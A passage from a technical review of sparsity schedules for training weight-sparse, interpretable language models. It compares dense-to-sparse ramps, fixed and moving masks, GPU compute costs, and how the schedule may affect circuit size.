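| Fixed sparse start | Random, already at the target density | Never changes |
| Moving sparse start | Random, already at the target density | Some weights drop out and others return |
| Dense start | Random, all nonzero | Shrinks along a ramp |
| Pretrained start | Trained, all nonzero | Shrinks along a ramp or in one step |

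Comparing the fixed and moving sparse starts shows how much a bad initial mask hurts the model when training can't correct it. Comparing the moving sparse start with the dense start shows whether the dense phase helps beyond correcting the mask.

### Long ramps, short ramps and no ramp

Gao and colleagues compared their standard ramp with no ramp, using the same three model widths as in their other sweeps. Their gradients and Adam moments are dense at any weight density, so the runs without a ramp start sparse but can change which weights are nonzero during training. The plotted losses range from about 1.2 to 1.4 across all widths and learning rates, so at a well-chosen learning rate the ramp can lower the loss by at most about 0.2, or 22% in perplexity. Without learning-rate decay, the plotted losses reach about 1.9, so omitting the ramp probably does much less harm than omitting the decay.

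They give no numbers for the very short ramps that reached a similar loss. If, for the same model, a long ramp gives a much lower loss than no ramp and a ramp of a few steps does about as well, then those few steps of dense training must account for most of the improvement. That would be surprising, because they happen during warmup, when the learning rate is at its lowest.

The two results may come from different models. Gao and colleagues caution that numbers from different plots are hard to compare because they ran many experiments at different times with slightly different settings. If they tried the rapid schedules at a higher target density, starting almost sparse may have mattered less.

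The learning rate may explain part of the benefit of a long ramp. Under the sharkfin schedule, a model that is sparse from the start has its learning rate multiplied by the full factor of 32 throughout. Its rate is about 31 times the annealed model's just after warmup, and more than three times as high on average over the run. Tuning the overall rate corrects the average but not the shape of the curve. The annealed model still trains at a low rate first and a high one later, which may help by itself. Training a model that is sparse throughout with the annealed model's learning-rate curve would test this. The learning rate can't explain a difference between a very short ramp and no ramp, because the two learning-rate curves are almost the same.

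Another possible explanation is that the mask keeps moving, and thousands of steps with dense gradients correct most of the bad choices in an early mask. A short ramp would then catch up with a long one by the end, and annealing could make training faster or more reliable without changing the final loss much. This explanation fits the rapid schedules well, but if it is right, a model with no ramp should also catch up if it trains for long enough.

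A long ramp seems useful but not essential for reaching a low loss. Comparing runs with no ramp, a 100-step ramp and a ramp over half of training would show where the benefit begins, provided all three had the same target density and separately tuned learning rates.

### Why fixed masks fall behind

The case against starting sparse comes mainly from 2019 research, most of it on image classifiers. Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* was more favorable to sparse starts than the rest. They trained a dense network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their original random values and trained again with the mask fixed. In small image classifiers, networks with 10% to 20% of their weights, or fewer, matched the full network's accuracy. With the same mask but new random values, the networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

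A good sparse start can therefore exist, but finding it this way takes a full dense training run. The method also had trouble with deeper networks until Frankle and colleagues, in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reset the surviving weights to their values from 0.1% to 7% of the way through training instead of to their initial values. This somewhat supports the idea that a short dense phase can be enough, but their masks came from fully trained networks, whereas a rapid schedule has only a few steps to choose one.

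In the same year, Gale, Elsen and Hooker tested larger models in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. They gradually pruned ResNet-50 and an English-to-German translation transformer, then trained networks from scratch with the masks that pruning had found. These networks did worse than the ones pruned during training, whether they started from the original random weights or new ones. A good mask was therefore not enough, and some aspect of training at higher density first also helped.

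In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues investigated why training with a fixed mask gives a worse solution than pruning. They compared sparse ResNet-50 solutions from the two methods. The loss fell steadily along a straight line from the random starting weights to the pruned solution, yet fixed-mask training still ended at the worse one. From there, the researchers could not find a path to the better solution along which the loss kept falling, using only the weights in the mask. They consistently found such paths when they allowed the other weights to be nonzero along the way.

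An invented example shows how extra weights can open a path. Suppose a network has two neurons, with incoming weights $a$ and $c$ and outgoing weights $b$ and $d$, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (ab + cd - 1)^2$$

With the second neuron masked, $c$ and $d$ are zero. The points $a = b = -1$ and $a = b = 1$ both have zero loss, but any continuous path between them passes through a point where $ab = 0$ and the loss is 1. If the second neuron is available, it can compensate while the first neuron's weights change sign. Setting $c = d = \sqrt{1-a^2}$ and keeping $b = a$ gives $ab + cd = 1$ as $a$ goes from $-1$ to $1$, so the loss stays at zero. At the end, $c$ and $d$ are zero again, and the network is as sparse as before.

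A dense phase provides these extra weights all at once, whereas a moving mask provides a few at a time but can do so throughout training.

### How moving masks narrow the gap

*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2020) introduced RigL, the standard method for training a network that is sparse from initialization but changes which weights are active during training. At regular intervals, RigL removes the smallest active weights and activates the same number of inactive ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. On ImageNet at 10% density, ResNet-50 reached about 66% accuracy with a fixed random mask, about 72% with RigL, and about 74% with gradual pruning from a dense start. The dense network reached about 77%.

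The moving mask thus closed about three-quarters of the gap between the fixed sparse start and the dense start. With five times as much training, RigL reached about 76% and overtook the shorter pruning run. Longer training can therefore provide part of what a dense phase does, at least in this network.

Gao and colleagues consider RigL similar to their own method, apart from a slightly different rule for dropping weights. But RigL also gives new connections more time to grow, which matters for a sparse start. It adds a connection at zero and keeps it in the mask until the next update, often 100 steps later, whereas with the projection a new connection must pass the threshold in a single step. A bad initial mask should therefore be harder to repair with the projection, which may be why Gao and colleagues see a benefit from annealing.

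Top-KAST, by Jayakumar and colleagues, avoids that obstacle. It uses only the largest weights to make predictions but updates a somewhat larger set, so weights just outside the mask can grow until they enter it.

A model can also start partly sparse. *Sparse Training via Boosting Pruning Plasticity with Neuroregeneration* (Liu et al., 2021) introduces GraNet, which lowers the density gradually. At each pruning step, GraNet removes more weights than the schedule requires and activates others with large gradients to make up the difference. One version starts at 50% density, and the paper reports that it beat several dense-start methods on ResNet-50 without longer training.

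A partly sparse start could be useful at a 0.1% target for a reason unrelated to regrowth. The table shows how starting density affects a linear ramp to 0.1%. The entry threshold is the size of the smallest weight kept at the first step, measured in standard deviations of normally distributed initial weights.

| Starting density | Entry threshold | Share of ramp from 0.2% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.10% |
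| 50% | 0.67 | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 11% |

A linear ramp that starts at 1% density gives the last halving about as much time as a cubic ramp from full density, but the method must remove 99% of the weights while they are still random. A start at 10% is a compromise. Its entry threshold is half that of a start at 0.1%, and its last halving is ten times as long as in the standard ramp. GraNet's results come from image classifiers at much higher densities, so they show only that partly sparse starts can work.

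### Language models that are sparse from the start

In language models, a mask that changes during training can do worse than a fixed one. Xiao and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model with a fixed mask, RigL, SET and SMET. SET activates missing weights at random, while SMET, their own method, combines warmup for new connections with a larger learning rate. The table shows the perplexity of each after 2.6 billion tokens.

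| Method | 50% density | 30% density | 20% density | 10% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET, random choice | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| SMET, choice by gradient | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

SET and RigL did worse than the fixed mask at every density, the reverse of the result in ResNet-50. This is probably because oversized updates to new connections made the loss jump. The jumps did not occur when Xiao and colleagues removed weights without adding new ones, and they became much smaller or disappeared when the team preserved the Adam averages of returning weights.

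With random choice, SMET's loss was 0.03 to 0.06 lower than the fixed mask's at every density, but Xiao and colleagues raised the learning rate only for the methods with moving masks. In their runs with warmup but without the larger rate, the moving mask was slightly better than the fixed one at 50% density and slightly worse at the lower densities. SMET's advantage may come from the learning rate rather than the moving mask. Training a model with the fixed mask at the same larger rate would test this.

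They also found that updating the mask every 100 steps worked best among intervals from 50 to 300. Shorter intervals seemed to add noise, and longer ones left bad connections in place. Gao and colleagues' projection can change the mask at every step, but its high entry threshold may keep the number of changes small.

The remaining gap to dense training depends on the model's size. Among models trained on 5.2 billion tokens, Xiao and colleagues found that lower density clearly hurt the 130-million-parameter model, while the 1-billion-parameter model stayed much closer to its dense counterpart, even at 10% density.

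Results on a smaller dataset are much less encouraging. *SHUFFLESPARSE* (2025) reports perplexities for RigL on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The dense model had a perplexity of 22.21.

| Density | RigL perplexity | Gap in loss to dense |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.34 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 22.80 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 23.79 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 29.87 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 53.76 | 0.88 |

The gap is small down to 40% density and grows quickly below that. The sparse model did better on other tests than its perplexity suggests. At 10% density it averaged 34.4% accuracy on five language benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the dense model. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the same text, and RigL was also the strongest method there at 10% density. The study's own method, which restricts nonzero weights to diagonals, came within 2.57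 points of RigL's perplexity on the smaller model. The large gap at 10% therefore isn't specific to one study's way of moving the mask, but the jumps in loss that Xiao and colleagues describe may account for some of it.

The largest set of experiments comes from Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*. They trained about 500 language models, some dense and the rest sparse from the start, at constant densities as low as 6.25%. The sparse models' masks changed during training, with new connections chosen at random. One check compared sparse models with a dense model of 1.92 billion parameters, which had a perplexity of 17.40. The best sparse run at 25% density had a perplexity of 17.19 in the paper's table but 18.15 in its text. At 12.5% density, the two figures are 18.26 and 19.59. Depending on which figures are right, the loss at 25% density was either slightly lower than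 the dense model's or 0.04 higher, and the loss at 12.5% was 0.05 or 0.12 higher.

Those results depended on retuning the learning rate. The best rate was four times the dense one at 25% density and eight times at 12.5%, in line with the $1/d$ rule. The sweep did not include the lower rates that the square-root rule would give, so it doesn't rule out that rule. Using the dense model's learning rate for the sparse start would probably have produced worse results and made the comparison misleading.

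### Sparse and dense starts on one scale

Neither of these studies trained the same model from a dense start, but their scaling laws allow an indirect comparison. For text that the model sees only once, Wu and colleagues fitted

$$L = \frac{A\left(d^{\,\epsilon} + P(1-d)^{\mu}\right)}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $d$ is the density, $N$ the number of nonzero weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, with $\epsilon = -0.0097$, $P = -0.273$, $\mu = 0.847$ and $\alpha = 0.327$. A dense model trained on the same data reaches the same loss if it has

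$$\left(d^{\,\epsilon} + P(1-d)^{\mu}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero ones. Frantar and colleagues' law gives the same multiple for a dense start. The last row is an extrapolation for both laws.

| Final density | Sparse start | Dense start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 12.5% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 6.25% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 3.6 |

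Dense and sparse starts work equally well at a final density of 50%. At 6.25%, a model trained from a sparse start needs about a third more nonzero weights to match one trained from a dense start. This rises to about 80% more at 0.1%, which is still a small gap given that the dense start is a thousand times denser at the first step.

The comparison is rough because the dense-start law comes from T5 and the sparse-start law from LLaMA-style models with different training settings. Limited data may also explain why the sparse-start multiple stops growing. Wu and colleagues argue that, with the same number of nonzero weights, a sparser model has more possible connections than it can make use of when the amount of text is fixed. In their smallest models, which had ample text, the loss kept falling as the density fell. The dense start's apparent advantage at low density could therefore shrink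 with more data. They note that sparse starts with abundant data remain largely unexplored, so the table is only a sign that the gap widens at low density and doesn't reliably measure it.

### Why a start at 0.1% is harder

The sparse language models above have densities of at least 6.25%, and a method that works there may not have time to find good connections at 0.1%. In Wu and colleagues' method, the share of connections replaced at each mask update falls from $\beta$ to zero along a cosine curve, so it averages $\beta/2$. If the mask changes every $\Delta T$ steps for $T$ steps, the number of new connections tried, as a share of all positions in the matrix, is

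$$\frac{T}{\Delta T}\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot d$$

If $T$ is 20,000 steps, $\Delta T$ is 100 and $\beta$ is 30%, the method makes $30d$ trials per possible connection, where $d$ is the density. At 10% density, that is three trials per possible connection, so nearly every one is tried at least once. At 0.1% density, the method tries only about 3% of them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues argued in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?* (2021) that a sparse start can match a dense one if the network tries enough connections during training. If so, choosing connections at random should work well at 10% density but badly at 0.1%, unless training is much longer.

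Dense gradients avoid this problem because they show at every step which missing connections would help. Gao and colleagues still believe their method could explore different masks more efficiently. Their optimization also leaves many dead neurons, and a sparse start could create more.

At 0.1% density, a neuron that reads from 2,048 channels and writes to 2,048 has on average about two incoming and two outgoing nonzero weights. If the initial mask is random, about $e^{-2.05}$, or 13%, of neurons have no incoming weights. About 24% lack incoming weights, outgoing weights or both, and 1.7% lack both. Neurons that lack both and have no bias are stuck even with dense gradients, because all their weights get zero gradient. The gradient for an incoming weight passes through the outgoing weights, which are all zero, and the gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation,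 which is also zero.

At 1% density, a neuron has about 20 incoming and 20 outgoing weights, so almost no neurons would be isolated. At 0.1%, Gao and colleagues' rule that protects four weights per neuron would prevent isolation from the start. Preventing isolation may be a better reason to use the rule in a model without a ramp than in an annealed one, where each neuron has had a chance to learn something before it loses most of its connections.

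### Starting from a trained dense model

Starting from a pretrained model avoids choosing the mask at random, and Jang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B show that it can work down to 1% density. Pruning that model to 0.1% would leave about seven million nonzero weights, within the range that Gao and colleagues studied. However, those weights would come from a network that learned its concepts while dense, so training would have to rearrange any overlap between those concepts.

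Gao and colleagues use pretrained models in a different way. They train a new sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Besides the ordinary pretraining loss, the training has three further terms:

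- The bridges must predict each model's activations accurately from the other's.
- The sparse model must give nearly the same predictions as the dense model when its later layers receive converted dense activations.
- The dense model's later layers must likewise reproduce its own predictions from converted sparse activations.

The dense model thus guides the sparse one without supplying its weights or mask. In a preliminary test with a four-layer dense model, Gao and colleagues changed a sparse channel that tracks the kind of quotation mark, then used a bridge to convert the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

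These experiments test whether the two models compute similar things. They don't show whether the dense model's guidance lowers the sparse model's loss or makes a ramp less necessary. Both effects are worth testing, because a trained dense model could provide useful gradients from the first step to a model that starts sparse.

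## How much computation does the dense part of a schedule cost?

A model needs fewer multiplications as its density falls, because multiplications by zero can be skipped. But skipping them saves time only below about 1% density, because graphics processors (GPUs) handle dense matrices much faster than scattered weights. The time a schedule can save therefore depends on how soon it gets below 1%, and the standard linear ramp takes half of training to do so.

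So far the saving is hypothetical. Gao and colleagues say their training code is unsuited to sparse kernels, the GPU routines that skip zeros, so a step takes them about the same time at any density. Jang and colleagues also found little difference in time when they trained LLaMA-2-7B at a target density of 5% on four GPUs, once with a gradual ramp and once after one-step pruning. With the same number of tokens, the runs took 10.3 and 10.4 hours, although the one-step model was at 5% density from the first training step.

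### Why zeros are hard to skip

An H100, a widely used training GPU, performs about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. The rest of the chip, including its general-purpose CUDA cores, performs about 60 trillion. Tensor Cores need regular, contiguous blocks of up to 128 by 256 entries. At 0.1% density, a block of that size has about 33 nonzero weights among 32,768 positions, so almost all the data loaded is zeros. CUDA cores can process nonzero weights individually, but they are about 16 times slower.

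If CUDA cores ran at full speed on scattered weights, they would be faster than the Tensor Cores below about 6% density (60 divided by 989). Gao and colleagues found that they are faster only at "sub-1% sparsity levels", by which they evidently mean under 1% of weights nonzero. Breaking even at 1% implies that the CUDA cores perform about 10 trillion useful operations per second, a sixth of their theoretical maximum. Poor sparse performance is common. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that official sparse kernels often run slower than dense ones despite doing far less arithmetic, and introduces faster replacements.

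Hardware built for sparse models would help, but Gao and colleagues conclude that it could not make them as efficient as dense models. Sending any weight to any arithmetic unit requires extra wiring, which takes up space on the chip.

Between 1% and 50% density, one partial remedy is the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Tensor Cores can skip half the work in such a matrix, which in theory doubles the speed, though Gao and colleagues generally got less. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, fitting them to the pattern would remove about 1% of them at 10% density, compared with 19% at 50% density. Training is harder to speed up than inference because the backward pass multiplies by the transposed matrix, where, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the zeros no longer line up in the way the hardware requires.

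Speedups in finished models can also be a poor guide to training speed. Jang and colleagues report that their model at 5% density generates text 3.23 times as fast as the dense one. They measured this while generating a single text on a consumer GPU, where most of the time goes into reading weights from memory, so having fewer weights helps directly. Training uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck.

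### A ramp over half of training

The table applies the 1% threshold to whole training runs with a target density of 0.1%. The last column gives the time for the matrix multiplications as a share of the time in a dense run. It assumes that sparse kernels match dense kernels in speed at exactly 1% density, that they take time proportional to density below that, and that every multiplication can use them.

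| Schedule | Mean density | Steps below 1% density | Time relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first 80% of training | 40.1% | 20.7% | 82% |
| Linear, first 50% | 25.1% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Cubic, first 50% | 12.6% | 60.4% | 48% |
| Exponential, first 50% | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45% |
| Linear, first 0.5% | 0.35% | 99.5% | 10% |

The mean densities follow from averaging the ramp with the hold phase. For the linear ramp over half of training, for example, the mean is

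$$0.5 \times 50.05\% + 0.5 \times 0.1\% \approx 25.1\%$$

Switching from the linear to the exponential schedule cuts mean density by a factor of 3.4 but training time by only 18%, so mean density greatly overstates the time saved. Most of the reduction happens at densities where sparsity doesn't make the GPU faster, since a step at 5% density takes as long as a step at 100%.

Compression papers usually count arithmetic operations, which understates how long gradual pruning takes on a GPU. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) counts operations for each pruning step in proportion to its density and notes that this assumes the algorithm exploits the zeros during training. By that count, the standard linear ramp would need 25% of the operations of a dense run, but it would take 55% of the time under the assumptions above.

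Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in their reproducibility report on *Rigging the Lottery*, found that gradual pruning often used about as much computation on average as training a network that starts sparse. This is plausible only at moderate target densities. A cubic ramp over half of training gives a mean density about twice a 10% target, but 126 times a 0.1% target.

Faster sparse kernels would make the choice of curve matter more. If they reached the theoretical break-even point of 6% density, the exponential schedule's time would fall from 45% to 28% of a dense run, while the linear schedule's would fall only from 55% to 49%. The linear schedule gains less because it spends little time between 6% and 1% density.

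### Dense gradients and dense moments

Even the steps at 0.1% density are expensive in the present method. For each weight matrix $W$, a training step has three multiplications of about equal size:

$$Y = WX, \qquad \Delta_X = W^\top \Delta_Y, \qquad \Delta_W = \Delta_Y X^\top$$

Here $X$ holds the layer's inputs for all the tokens in the batch, $Y$ holds its outputs, and $\Delta$ marks the gradient of the loss with respect to each matrix. The first two multiplications involve $W$, so a sparse kernel can skip the zeros in $W$. The third multiplies two dense matrices to get the gradient for the weights. It doesn't involve $W$, so making $W$ sparser doesn't reduce the computation it needs.

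Only a few entries of this gradient affect the model. With plain gradient descent, the projection keeps the k largest entries of the updated matrix, so the gradients for the others go unused. But the method has to compute the updates to determine which entries to keep. Gao and colleagues expect to solve the memory problem by selecting the largest entries during the multiplication, without storing the full gradient, but they consider the arithmetic a greater challenge.

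With a dense weight gradient, a step at density $d$ takes the following share of a dense step's time:

$$\frac{2\min(1,\; d/0.01) + 1}{3}$$

At 0.1% density this comes to 40%, and it could not fall below a third even if the other two multiplications took no time. With the linear ramp over half of training, a whole run would take 70% of the time of a dense run, compared with 63% for the exponential ramp and 40% for the very short one. Computing the weight gradient sparsely therefore saves more time than changing the curve.

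Sparse activations could also reduce the computation needed for the weight gradient, since a zero in $X$ removes work from the third multiplication. The models of Gao and colleagues already set three in four activations to zero, but unstructured zeros are as hard for Tensor Cores to exploit in activations as in weights. The kernels in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* are meant for much higher sparsity, above 99%. An interpretable model may not be able to go that far, since Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

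The Adam moments are the other dense part. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at 0.1% density has 4,194 nonzero weights but about 8.4 million moments, two for every position. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues kept only the moments that seemed most important, up to some multiple of L0. Training got noticeably worse at every reasonable multiple they tried, whichever of several measures of importance they used. They don't say why, but one possible reason is that weights without moments return to the model with empty averages, which Xiao and colleagues found can make the loss jump.

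They suggest using a simpler optimizer such as SGD or signSGD, accepting worse training if the saving is large enough, or combining sparse Adam moments with Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam that needs less memory. Changing the optimizer could also change which schedule works best, since the learning rate, the moments and the return of zeroed weights all depend on the optimizer.

Selecting the k largest entries also takes significant time, which doesn't shrink with density if every position must still be checked. The standard PyTorch routine sorts the entries, but Gao and colleagues made selection much faster by searching for the threshold that leaves k entries above it. Approximate selection also seems tolerable during most of training, as long as selection is exact in the last few steps. But one approximate method made training worse because it divided the matrix into groups that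 coincided with its rows, which imposed an unintended structure on the mask.

### Choosing the mask less often

To avoid a dense gradient at every step, Gao and colleagues propose approximating the selection or spreading its cost over many steps, as RigL does. RigL needs the dense gradient only when it updates the mask. If a forward pass takes $f_D$ operations in the dense model and $f_S$ in the sparse one, and the mask changes every $\Delta T$ steps, Evci and colleagues put the average cost of a step at

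$$\frac{3 f_S\,\Delta T + 2 f_S + f_D}{\Delta T + 1}$$

A model with a fixed mask uses $3f_S$ of computation per step. At 10% density, RigL with a mask update every 100 steps uses only 3% more. At 0.1% density, the same interval makes RigL use 4.3 times as much computation as a fixed mask, because a single dense gradient takes more computation than hundreds of sparse steps. Evci and colleagues say the interval must exceed one over the density for the extra work to stay proportional to density, which means more than 1,000 steps at 0.1%. A 20,000-step run would then have fewer than 20 mask updates.

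On a GPU, the occasional dense gradient adds less time than expected from its operation count, because it runs on fast Tensor Cores while the sparse steps run on slow CUDA cores. Under the table's assumptions, computing a dense gradient every 100 steps would add about 3% to training time at 0.1% density, and computing one every 10 steps would add about 30%. An interval of 100 steps would keep nearly all of the saving and allow about 200 updates.

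Less frequent selection would change the method, though. If selection ran every 100 steps, a zeroed weight would have a hundredth as many chances to return, and the mask might hardly change unless new connections had time to grow between updates, as they do in RigL.

In *Top-KAST*, Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) compute gradients only for the active weights and the next-largest group by magnitude, so they never need the dense gradient. Recomputing the mask every 100 steps worked about as well as doing so at every step. On ResNet-50, the method did better than RigL at densities of 2% and 1%, the lowest at which they compared the two.

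Picking the extra weights at random was far better at 10% density but far worse at lower densities. Jayakumar and colleagues had to add a penalty that shrinks the weights being trained, to keep the initial random choice from becoming permanent. Their approach also relies on discarded weights keeping their values, so it can't simply be added to the projection.

### What a very short ramp would save

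Gao and colleagues say that annealing over a large part of training would be "a massive cost" if they scaled up significantly, though the extra computation is manageable for their existing small models. Most of it could be avoided if the very short ramps they also tried work as well at scale. With sparse weight gradients, a run that ramps over the first 0.5% of training would be about five times as fast as one with the standard linear ramp. With dense gradients it would be only about 1.7 times as fast, so shortening the ramp helps much more when the gradients are also sparse.

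A long ramp would then have to beat a short one that had trained on up to five times as many tokens. Evci and colleagues made this kind of comparison on ResNet-50 at 10% density. RigL beat gradual pruning when it trained five times as long, using 52% of the operations of dense training compared with 51% for gradual pruning. At 10% density, however, those savings in operations would not translate into time saved on an H100, and nobody has run the equivalent test at 0.1%. The extra tokens might also make the circuits larger.

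A short ramp doesn't reduce peak memory, because the model is still dense at the first step. Evci and colleagues point out that a method that starts dense can't train a sparse model larger than the largest dense model that can be trained. A model with one billion nonzero weights at 0.1% density would start with a trillion. At four bytes per number, the weights and Adam moments alone would take up 12 terabytes, the full memory of 150 80-gigabyte GPUs. Starting at 1% density would cut this to about 120 gigabytes, plus the space needed to store the weights' positions, if the moments could be sparse too, but the model would have to start with a randomly chosen mask.

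## Does the schedule change how compact the circuits are?

No known study has made a controlled comparison of ramp shapes by circuit size. The studies that compared cubic with linear ramps, or dense with sparse starts, measured loss or accuracy. The only direct evidence about circuits is two short remarks by Gao and colleagues, one about a bug in their density schedule and one about longer training. Both sides have plausible arguments, but several steps in those arguments are conjecture.

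### The bug in the embedding schedule

The bug made three sets of parameters sparse abruptly, about midway through training: the embeddings, which write each token into the residual stream; the unembeddings, which turn the final residual stream into scores for the next token; and the biases, constants that a layer adds to its outputs. The attention and MLP weights became sparse gradually, as planned. Gao and colleagues kept the bug because fixing it seemed to make both capability and interpretability very slightly worse.

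They published evidence only for the capability half of this claim, and gave no circuit sizes with or without the fix. They trained models of width 256, 512 and 1,024 at a range of learning rates, with and without the fix, and plotted the cross-entropy loss. The loss axis runs from 1.175 to 1.35 across all widths and rates, so at a well-chosen rate the fix changed the loss by less than 0.175, and their phrase "very slightly" suggests a much smaller change. They reported no repeated runs with different seeds, so the difference in loss could be chance.

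The bug also affected only a small part of the model. At the usual width of 2,048, with eight layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the embedding and unembedding matrices hold about 8.4 million of 411 million weights, or 2%. If the narrower models in the sweep also had eight layers, the share was 4% at width 1,024 and 14% at width 256. The result therefore gives little information about how a sudden cut would affect the attention and MLP weights.

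The embeddings still matter for circuits, because every circuit starts from them. At 0.1% density, a token writes to about two residual channels on average. One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand counts how deeply a Python list is nested. In that circuit, the embedding of the opening bracket writes to three channels, and the rest of the circuit depends on them.

The bug made the cut in embedding density steeper and also kept the embeddings dense for longer. If the cut came halfway through training, the embeddings had a mean density of about 50% over the run, compared with 25% under the planned ramp. The slight improvement may have come from the extra dense training, and the steepness may even have done some harm. A sudden cut a quarter of the way through training would have the same mean density as the planned ramp, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of steepness.

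Even so, the bug is some evidence that a steep cut doesn't have to ruin the circuits, at least when it affects few weights and half of training remains.

### More tokens, larger circuits

Gao and colleagues also report that training on more tokens improves pretraining loss but generally makes the circuits larger. They found no overall improvement in the trade-off between capability and interpretability. They report this in one sentence, without numbers, and only for token budgets near the ones they used.

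Suppose that varying L0 under the standard recipe gives circuits of 1,000 edges at a loss of 1.20 and 1,400 edges at a loss of 1.15. A new schedule that reaches a loss of 1.15 with 1,400 edges would not improve the trade-off, because raising L0 would have done the same. Reaching that loss with 1,200 edges would be an improvement, while needing 2,000 edges would be worse than the standard recipe, even though the loss is lower than 1.20.

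By this standard, the bug may have been a real improvement, since it seemed to help both measures, while longer training was not.

The token result doesn't show which part of the schedule makes circuits grow. In the standard recipe, the ramp takes half of training, so a longer run would lengthen both the ramp and the hold phase, but Gao and colleagues don't say whether they kept these proportions when they added tokens. Ending the ramp later might keep circuits smaller if the longer hold phase made them grow, while ending it earlier might do so if the longer ramp was the cause.

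Perhaps neither is responsible, and any schedule that makes training more effective could enlarge the circuits, just as extra tokens do. With L0 fixed, a model that learns more patterns has to fit them into the same number of nonzero weights, so more of its neurons may have to serve several purposes. This explanation is conjecture.

### Why loss can't stand in for circuit size

Loss and circuit size can vary independently. The sparse and dense models whose circuits differed 16-fold in size had the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also tried two smaller design changes that had little effect on loss. Attention sinks, learned constants that let an attention head ignore the text when nothing in it is relevant, made the attention circuits cleaner. Adding information about each token's position made the activation patterns inside attention heads sparser.

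The finding that very short ramps reach a similar final test loss therefore doesn't show whether they produce similar circuits. The same limitation applies to the sweep of ramp end points and to every compression result.

Researchers probably rely on loss because measuring circuit size takes much more work. Gao and colleagues tune their pruning method separately for each model and task, using 32 rounds of eight pruning runs. For 20 tasks, that is 5,120 runs per model. They found that results are poor in the first rounds and improve dramatically towards the end, so a shorter search could hide a small difference between two schedules.

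Circuit size alone doesn't determine how easy a model is to understand. The list-nesting circuit has only four edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. They also tested whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, roughly on and off. With the total number of parameters fixed, lowering L0 made circuits smaller but generally made this reduction work less well. A schedule could therefore shrink the circuits while making their nodes harder to describe.

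### Circuits from an exponential ramp

At least one published set of circuits comes from a model with a different ramp shape. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small on educational web text. Density stayed at 100% for the first 1% of training, then fell exponentially to 20% at 80% of the way through training. They divided the learning rate by the square root of the density, as in the sharkfin schedule.

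They extracted circuits 58% of the way through training, when the density was 31.5%. The model was still losing weights and had not had a hold phase. They also didn't train a second model with a different ramp shape, so the experiment can't show whether the exponential ramp gave smaller circuits than a linear one would have.

Yan and colleagues' results are another example of how loss is a poor guide to a model's circuits. They used the sparse model as a baseline for their own method, which approximates each weight matrix of a trained dense model as the product of two sparse ones. The units between the two factors serve as the parts of a circuit. After some fine-tuning, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the baseline. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in their attention and MLP matrices.

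Circuit sizes were broadly similar on two tasks, comparing numbers and choosing the right pronoun. The other two tasks were completing code documentation and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. On these, removing the selected circuit from the sparse model barely hurt its performance or improved it, so the method had not found the parts the model needed. The circuits in the converted model worked on all four tasks.

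The difference may come from the circuit search. In the sparse model, the search considered only MLP neurons and left out the attention channels, which may be essential for these two tasks. The converted model is also evidence about whether a model's history limits its circuits, because it had usable circuits even though it was dense throughout pretraining and became sparse afterwards. But this result may not apply to ordinary pruning, because the conversion creates new units instead of only removing connections.

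### Why the schedule might matter

The first argument is that training removes weights while the model's concepts are still spread over many neurons. Suppose a concept reaches the next layer through $n$ neurons, each with an activation of $1/\sqrt n$ and an outgoing weight of $1/\sqrt n$. The total effect is the same for any $n$:

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n} = 1$$

A concept might be represented by one neuron with a weight of 1 or by 16 neurons with weights of 0.25 each. Top-k magnitude projection keeps only the largest weights, so its threshold rises as density falls. A slow ramp gives the model time to move the concept into fewer neurons before the threshold reaches 0.25. After a fast cut, the model may keep only the connections that happened to be slightly above the threshold. If eight of the 16 survive, training may strengthen those eight, leaving a circuit with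 eight edges when one would be enough.

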